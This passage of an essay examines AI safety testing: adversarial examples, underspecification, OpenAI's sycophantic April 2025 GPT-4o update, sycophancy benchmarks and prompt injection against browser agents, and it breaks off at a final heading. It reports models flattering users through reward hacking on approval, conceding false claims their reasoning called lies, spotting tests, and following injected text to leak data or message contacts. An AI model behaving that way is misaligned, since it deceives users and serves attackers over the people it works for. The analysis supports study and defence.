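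Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes but were locked in a race. This is one person's impression of two large workforces, and it concerns the stakes rather than particular failures. But if he is right about Anthropic, teaching its staff more about the danger would do little good, because they already understand it.

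### Alchemy or engineering?

Reading existing research helps only if someone has already worked out why systems fail. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in a speech at NeurIPS that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He and Ben Recht were receiving a test-of-time award for an earlier paper.

Rahimi complained that researchers relied on tricks without knowing why they worked, and had no rigorous way to choose between designs. François Chollet, another computer scientist at Google, agreed that people relied on "folklore and magic spells", according to MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018). A method can work well without its users knowing why, but they then have trouble predicting when it will stop working.

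Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples included the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple problems and take up complicated ones only once they have practical importance.

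LeCun's most persuasive argument came from the history of his own field. Training a neural network is a little like walking downhill in fog over ground with many valleys, and nobody could prove that the walk would end in the lowest one. Other methods had only one valley, so mathematicians could prove they would reach the bottom. He wrote that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of these methods, even though neural networks often worked very well. He compared this to looking under a street light for keys dropped somewhere else.

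In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed with much of this and wrote that "alchemical approaches are important" because they speed up the work and fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain the separate parts of a system, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by intuition. LeCun's reply works well against a demand for theory before invention, but Rahimi hadn't asked researchers to wait for a complete theory or to do "math for math's sake".

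The two also worried about different risks. LeCun worried that researchers would never try good methods, as happened in the lost decade. But his historical examples are about invention, and a method can be well worth inventing before anyone knows enough to let it choose a medical treatment. His examples, such as the telescope, also don't involve attackers trying to make the technology fail. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the alchemy that Rahimi described to cryptography before it had modern theory. Cryptographers do face opponents, and a code that has worked for years may fail as soon as a cleverer opponent appears.

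Some years later, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever also used the word "alchemy". LeCun again objected to people dismissing "bona fide engineering and empirical science", according to VentureBeat.

### Adversarial examples

By 2017, researchers knew that attackers could fool neural networks. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that image classifiers could mislabel pictures after changes that people could hardly see. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

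Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation in 2014. Suppose that a model multiplies the brightness of each point in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A score above some threshold means "cat". If an attacker changes every one of d brightness values by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by:

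ε × m × d

Each change is tiny, but they all add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are of equal size, random changes typically move the score by only about:

ε × m × √d

A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. The attacker's change therefore shifts the output about 390 times as much as a typical random one, although both alter each value by the same amount. Real networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough for the explanation to hold.

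A tester who adds random noise to a million pictures may see almost no errors, even if small, deliberately chosen changes would fool the model. Later work showed that this weakness was hard to repair. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied, often unintentionally, on making it hard to calculate which changes would fool the model. Better attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The inventors had tested their defences against attacks that were too weak to expose the problem.

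That result supports Rahimi's concern, because people had mistaken a defence that worked in their tests for one they understood. It also supports LeCun, because researchers exposed the mistake through careful experiments, without a general theory of neural networks. Mathematicians have since proved that some models resist any change to their inputs up to a certain size. These proofs cover only the kind of change they describe, so an attacker may use a different kind.

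### Underspecified models

A model can also fail without an attacker because its training data did not settle what it should learn. Imagine a program that looks for disease in photographs of the eye. In the training hospital, staff happened to photograph every sick patient with a new camera and every healthy patient with an old one. Let x be 1 if the eye shows disease and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be 1 for the new camera and 0 for the old one. The program might calculate:

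prediction = a × x + (1 − a) × c

Because x and c are always equal in that hospital, the prediction is right for any value of a. If a is 1, the program has learned to recognise the disease. If a is 0, it has learned to recognise the camera. More tests at the same hospital can't distinguish the two versions, because both get every answer right. At another hospital, the prediction for a sick patient photographed with an old camera equals a, so the version with a = 1 finds the disease and the version with a = 0 misses it.

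In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google examined real systems for a problem they called underspecification, in which models that score equally well in testing can behave differently in use. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing little more than the random numbers that set its starting weights. The copies had almost identical scores on the usual tests but behaved differently on tests designed to resemble particular difficulties of real use. For example, copies of a model for detecting eye disease differed in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

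This is close to the simple experiments Rahimi had asked for. Developers can train several copies of a model, see where their answers disagree, and then collect more varied data or write tests for those cases. Training many copies is hardly practical for a frontier model that takes months to train. Even with a smaller model, agreement doesn't prove safety, because every copy may have learned the same wrong thing. The agent that ignored the moved coin had a similar problem, because its training was consistent with either goal.

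Underspecification would also make a better survey question than most of Field's terms. A researcher could show developers two models with equal test scores and ask whether they expect both to be equally safe in a different hospital. Someone who had never heard the term might still answer correctly and explain which test to run next.

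## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how companies test before release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, after it had done well on the company's tests. The updated model flattered people, which the tests did not measure, and OpenAI withdrew it within five days. Similarly, the eye-disease models had equal scores but behaved differently with a new camera.

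Researchers call this failure sycophancy, meaning that a model praises, agrees with or reassures its users when it should not. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This behaviour is a safety problem when people ask a chatbot about their health, their marriage or a plan to confront somebody.

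Most of what outsiders know about the update comes from OpenAI, which published a short account within days and a longer one on 2 May. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Neither account gives test scores, the number of testers who had doubts or the name of whoever approved the launch.

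### How the training changed

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. To make an update, staff test many small training changes separately and then combine them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on things such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

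The April update combined changes meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone shows the model a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the thumbs have 20 per cent of the total weight, the candid answer's advantage is:

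(0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.08

Training still favours candour, so the change looks safe. Developers then try a second new signal with the same weight and the same bias towards pleasant answers, and it also looks safe by itself. When they combine the two, the main signal has only 60 per cent of the weight, and the result is:

(0.6 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.4) = −0.04

The flattering answer now scores higher. Reinforcement learning repeats such comparisons over many answers, so even a small advantage can lead the model to flatter users routinely. This is a kind of reward hacking in which the reward is users' approval.

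A thumbs-up records how someone felt on reading an answer, before they could know whether a business based on it would fail. In its first account of the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### What the tests missed

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
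| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users given the new model | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly tested for deliberate misuse, but flattery put ordinary users who trusted the model at risk.

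The A/B test used some of the same evidence as the training, so both could fail for the same reason. If developers reward a model for earning thumbs-up and then count thumbs-up to see whether it has improved, a model that flatters users will pass. Including more users would have made OpenAI's results more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, although they did not explicitly report sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

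Sycophancy was well known before the update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes two earlier studies, in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues then studied sycophancy in five AI assistants. OpenAI says that its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and that its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

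The missing test was therefore mainly a gap in practice. The decision to launch is easier to defend, because the testers' warnings were vague and look clearer in hindsight. If a company cancelled every release that made somebody uneasy, it would release very little. But OpenAI could have spent a few more days finding out what bothered its testers, and neither account mentions a deadline that prevented this.

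### Withdrawal and repairs

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored users' reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

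OpenAI responded quickly compared with the Therac-25's makers. It could do so because users complained publicly and the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, which let the company replace every copy at once.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them exactly or an A/B test looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

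The next major model, GPT-5, also had a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which summarises the model's system card (OpenAI's published report on the model and its tests). Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering, where lower is better. That is a large improvement on one test, but a model trained to avoid a behaviour may learn to avoid only the forms its developers look for.

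### Flattery in the models of 2026

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots for kinds of flattery less obvious than open praise. They gave the chatbots 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had decided that each poster was at fault. An AI judge then checked whether the chatbots validated the poster, softened their criticism or accepted the poster's version of events.

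For a fourth measure, the researchers gave the chatbots 1,000 other quarrels, each told once from each person's side. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it told both people they were not at fault.

Klem and Peters tested both the consumer apps and the application programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use to connect their own software to a model. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic across all four measures.

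| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The difference matters because researchers mostly test through the API. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96 per cent of which used the API. Apps add instructions, memory and other features, and researchers may learn little about the product people use from a test that leaves them out. Klem and Peters could not determine which features caused the differences.

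These percentages probably overstate the harm, because sympathy can be a good way to begin an answer to someone who has behaved badly, and the forum's users are not moral authorities. Taking both sides of the same quarrel is harder to excuse. DeepSeek did this in 82.3 per cent of cases through its API but only 43.0 per cent in its app.

Overt praise seems to have declined more clearly. Klem and Peters report an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, who held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found that the average intensity of sycophancy in ChatGPT fell from 1.66 to 0.78. A developer could greatly reduce overt praise and still have a model that tells people what they want to hear.

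Long arguments expose another weakness. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used an AI model to play a mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn and never changed their mind. One set of 100 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and another with a request for advice based on a stereotype. The researchers counted a collapse only when the chatbot stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

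| Model | False fact: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude also acted as the judge, although a human checker agreed with its verdicts 88 per cent of the time. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the figures don't estimate how often chatbots give way in ordinary use. But a five-turn test can miss a lot. GPT-5.6 Terra never gave way on a stereotype within five turns, but did so in a fifth of the longer conversations.

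When the models gave in, their reasoning often still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found this in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed where the reasoning was readable. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and DeepSeek eventually agreed, although its reasoning had described agreeing as a lie. Teaching such a model more facts would not solve the problem.

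Companies' own results can look much better. Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 and Opus 5 an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). But that audit looked for unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so a model with a low score could still give way under pressure. Two well-known tests have ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Anyone who claims that a developer has fixed sycophancy therefore needs to specify the kind of sycophancy, the product and the length of conversation.

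### How long companies test

About two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some people testing its o3 model had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

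Both sides could be right. Automated tests can run thousands of prepared questions in hours, but people need time to explore an unfamiliar model and follow up on what seems odd. Running the same automated tests for longer would not have stopped the April update, but giving people a few more days to talk to the model might have.

It is hard to tell whether testers had more time in 2026, because companies tend to publish what they tested and how the model scored, and say less about how long testers had. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that capabilities were advancing faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal tests, and that the company ended up relying on general impressions once its model had become too capable for them. This is a critic's reading. OpenAI's experience suggests that impressions deserve some weight, but they are a poor replacement for a test that has become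 too easy.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its section on alignment with a candid warning that observing no failures in tests does not show that a model is reliable across settings. That warning would have helped readers on the day of release.

### Missing reports and blank tables

Some companies have released models with little or no published evidence of safety testing. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what developers had disclosed about dangerous capabilities in models from 2024 and early 2025. It looked for tests run both before and after the developer added safeguards. The earlier tests show what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work.

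OpenAI reported tests of its o1 model both with and without safeguards. But it released Deep Research, a tool based on o3, with only a "medium" risk rating and a promise to publish a report later. Anthropic published tests of Claude 3.5 without safeguards, and Google published tests of Gemini 1.5 with them. Meta made only one vague statement about chemical, biological and similar risks from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

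Companies may run tests that they never publish, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes about its own comparison of seven leading models. The ticks in its tables show that developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on general capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 on benchmarks for safety and responsible use. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

The blanks make it hard for outsiders to compare models or check a company's claims. The models may have been tested anyway, and even a full table would not show that they were safe. The nine safety benchmarks cover such things as social bias, factual accuracy and compliance with harmful requests. None tests for flattery, so the April update could have done well on all nine.

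A broader measure also suggests that companies have become less transparent. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps in disclosure included training data and what happens after a model's release.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. These counts are a weak measure of how well developers understand their products, although people often cite them as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

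One problem is that the database mixes very different events. Stanford HAI's examples include a developer's failure, in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after an update relaxed its filters. In its other examples, criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans, and fraudsters copied an American fabric retailer's website. The AI may have worked exactly as intended in those cases.

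Human editors review each submission, which improves the records but favours English-language news and events that attract attention. An automated count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached 435 in January 2026 alone. The two totals differ so much because the OECD's system searches news in many languages and uses a different method.

The counts also aren't adjusted for how much AI is used. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* points out that more cases become public as more organisations use AI. Boiler explosions on the western rivers multiplied even as steamboat travel became safer. AI use could likewise be getting safer, or it could be getting more dangerous, and the database isn't enough to tell which. It doesn't weight incidents by size either, so a fault that reaches hundreds of millions of people could count the same as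 one fake website.

In a survey of businesses by McKinsey and Stanford, the share reporting any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. But among businesses that had an incident, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

### Grading companies and counting staff

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. For its December 2025 index, it collected public documents and questionnaire answers, and asked eight outside experts to grade eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received Ds, and Alibaba a D−.

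No company scored above a D on preparing for catastrophic loss of control. The grades are more useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise than for judging what they do internally, because a firm that tests carefully but publishes little can score badly. The grades also depend on the experts' opinions of good practice.

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion column, also published in Mint, reported an estimate that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

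The columnist asked the companies for figures. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. The firm defined such work broadly, counting temporary fellows, participants in programmes that pay for reports of faults, and some staff with general titles such as "member of technical staff". A search of public pages will still miss people.

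OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none gave its own number. Anthropic said that all its main teams worked on safety, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risk. xAI did not respond. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who makes a product refuse dangerous requests may not have "safety" in their job title. But it would be easier to accept if the companies published their own counts and clearly defined who was included.

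Even an accurate count of safety staff would not show what went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI already employed people who studied emotional reliance and testers who felt that the model was off. It needed a launch process in which their findings could cause a delay, and hiring more of them would not have created one by itself.

### The case for learning from release

OpenAI has long argued that developers need to learn from public use, and its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to do this cautiously. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version in February and larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

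OpenAI could not take back the published versions because anyone could download them, but the delay gave researchers time to study a weaker model before a stronger one became available. The good outcome is hard to interpret because the fears may have been exaggerated, or the model may have been too weak to help criminals much.

OpenAI later developed this approach into a policy it calls iterative deployment. The company releases increasingly capable systems, learns how people use and abuse them, and gives society time to adjust. OpenAI also has a financial interest in this policy because it earns money from releases, but that does not make the policy wrong.

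The April update supports, in one respect, the argument that developers can learn some things only after release. OpenAI had not realised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Prepared test questions cannot show what people will choose to ask. Use may also be the only way to learn how a chatbot affects someone over months, whether people come to depend on it, and how it behaves when its memory contains years of one person's worries.

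Researchers had been measuring flattery in AI models for years, so OpenAI could have tested for it without exposing 500 million people to it. Users discovered the problem quickly, but the company already knew how to look for it.

### Rehearsing a release

OpenAI has since found a way to learn some of the same things before a launch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations cover too little, use unrepresentative questions and are easy for models to recognise as tests. They instead take real ChatGPT conversations, replace the old model's answer with one from the new model, and use automated checks to look for bad behaviour.

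OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Across the models studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger.

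The method also made tests harder to detect. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests. It classified some traditional evaluations as tests almost every time.

Replaying conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent one message, a failure at that rate would affect 2,500 of them. A sample of a million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

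Testing the new model on conversations begun by its predecessor would probably have helped with the April update, provided that someone had set the automated checks to look for flattery. It might be less good at detecting models that give in gradually, as Tang and colleagues observed, because the new model writes only one answer in each conversation. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but it still considers this a possible way to improve the test.

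### When release costs too much

The harm from a faulty release depends on how many people receive it, how often it harms them and how long the developer takes to withdraw it. If an update seriously harmed one user in a million, releasing it to 500 million people would seriously harm 500, while a trial with 1 per cent of them would harm five.

A gradual release reduces harm only if someone is measuring the right thing during the early stages. If an update harms five of 5 million users, those five may not complain or know that the model was responsible, and the rest may be pleased with it. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release of this kind, and it made the update look better.

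Learning from release is sensible when the developer can undo a failure by restoring the old version, as with an irritating tone or a poor answer to an unusual request. It is much harder to justify when one failure could kill many people, when the developer is publishing weights it cannot recall, or when the harm falls on people who never chose to use the product. An agent can also delete files or send money, and restoring an earlier model will not reverse those actions.

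In those cases the developer needs evidence before release and sometimes has to wait for it, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it shelved a planned model after internal tests. Waiting means people lose whatever benefits the model would have brought. That loss is easiest to accept when the developer could get the missing evidence in a few days, for example by investigating a tester's complaint that the model feels wrong.

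## AI agents released with prompt injection unsolved

Developers knew about prompt injection before they released agents that browse the web, and they had no complete fix. That makes it a harder problem than the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. OpenAI could have tested for flattery, and it could withdraw the model once users complained. In a prompt injection, somebody puts text where an agent will read it, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. An agent asked to summarise a user's unread mail might follow an instruction in one email and forward the user's tax documents to a stranger.

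### Instructions and data in one stream

Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The comparison explains well how the attack works but is misleading about how to prevent it.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the database may run it and return everyone's records. Programmers have a structural fix called a parameterised query, in which the website sends a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

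A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it reads as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all of them together. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

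Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to ignore commands in it and try to detect attacks. These methods make attacks fail more often, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish data from instructions. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

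Strictly separating instructions from data would also interfere with ordinary work. Someone who tells an agent to do what their manager asked in her last email wants it to follow instructions in that email. The agent then has to judge whose instructions to follow and how far to follow them, which is much harder than inserting a value into a database command.

### From chatbots to browsers

Prompt injection could do little damage when models only wrote replies, but it became more dangerous as developers connected them to private data and tools. In June 2025 researchers identified a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email could carry hidden instructions that took effect when the user asked for a summary of their inbox, according to ilsoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco*. The browser company Brave found that when a user asked the agent in Perplexity's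 Comet browser to summarize a page, instructions on the page could make the agent open banking sites and fetch one-time passcodes from the user's email.

Browser agents are risky because the user may already be logged in to many accounts in the browser. Since 1995 browsers have enforced a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. An agent can cross that boundary because it acts for the user, who has access to both sites. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, a prompt injection on one page could expose data from other sites.

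When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that prompt injection was an unsolved problem. He also described the company's defences, which Fortune (2025) listed as systems for blocking attack campaigns quickly, a "logged out mode" without access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites. People soon posted examples of successful attacks. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

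OpenAI was candid about the risk and kept Atlas on the market. According to Fortune (2025), Brave published research after the Atlas launch warning that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to prompt injection.

### How often the attacks work

For years, hardly anyone published figures on the risk of prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by product and number of attempts, with and without extra safeguards. The table combines those results with Anthropic's figures for an earlier model and figures from VentureBeat and OpenAI for later ones.

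| Model and setting | What the rate measures | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Average success per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Success on one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use | Success within 15 attempts | Not given | 8.5% |

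The rows show that safeguards help, but a persistent attacker can still get through some of them. The rows are not a ranking, because the attacks, settings and numbers of attempts differ.

Recent models have quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 per cent against its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The 8.5 per cent in the table comes from a separate set of 1,810 attacks assembled by the security firm Gray Swan, which succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

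Claude Opus 5, released in July, did well on another Gray Swan test, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. TechFeed puts the attack success rate at 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. The model also resisted the attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. Based on that result, The Decoder titled its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 129 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 2.3 per cent in similar ones. The coding results are also a reason for caution. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one test, but an attacker that adapted its methods later succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. The later test may have been harder, in which case the earlier zero was due as much to weaker attacks as to the model's resistance.

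Outside researchers continue to get past AI agents' defenses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days. In August the security firm Zenity described more than 20 problems in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. OpenAI's Atlas had the strongest protections of the products tested, but Zenity still made it send a message to every contact in a user's WhatsApp account, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas, so the attacks may not work on the current version.

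### What a 1 per cent success rate means

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That chance rises to 50 per cent after 69 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. An attacker can send 300 emails at almost no cost, so a 1 per cent failure rate is poor for a security measure, though it would be excellent for a spelling checker.

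The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5 measured attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column shows what the success rates would have been if each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, though real attempts are rarely independent.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
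|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, if one task in a hundred were always vulnerable and the other 99 never were, the average success rate would stay at 1 per cent however many times the attacker tried.

Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, because someone who can see how the agent reacts learns from each failure. The fiftieth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. David C therefore advises companies to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still practising.

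If an attacker sends the same message to a million users and the success rate is 1 per cent, the average number of victims is 10,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, nearly every such message will have about 10,000 victims. But the users may all have the same model, and a message that works on one copy may work on the rest. In that case, one message in 100 might work on all million users and the other 99 on none.

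TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the published percentages measure attacks in test environments. They don't give the chance that a particular user will suffer an attack, because testers choose attacks that have a good chance of working, while most web pages contain no attack. To estimate the real risk, a developer would also need to know how often its agents meet malicious text and what they can access when they do.

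### What agent developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about prompt injection than most companies that sell agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information available at the end of 2025. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. It found capability benchmark results for nine.

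Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the other companies build on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The model developer's tests, which these companies might reasonably cite, may be a poor guide to the safety of an agent with different tools, memory and permissions, as Leon Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The results for Opus 4.6 support him, because the model resisted every attack in the coding environment but often failed with a graphical interface.

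Browser agents had the most freedom to act without asking, and 60 per cent of their safety entries in the index lacked information. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside test for Perplexity's Comet, although the company had published research on reducing prompt injection.

As with the missing results for frontier models, an empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, but they gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and made changes for the four that sent substantive comments. Some companies may keep results private to avoid helping attackers, though that is a poor reason to withhold an overall success rate. A customer choosing between two browser agents would usually have been unable to compare their resistance to prompt injection.

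### The case for shipping

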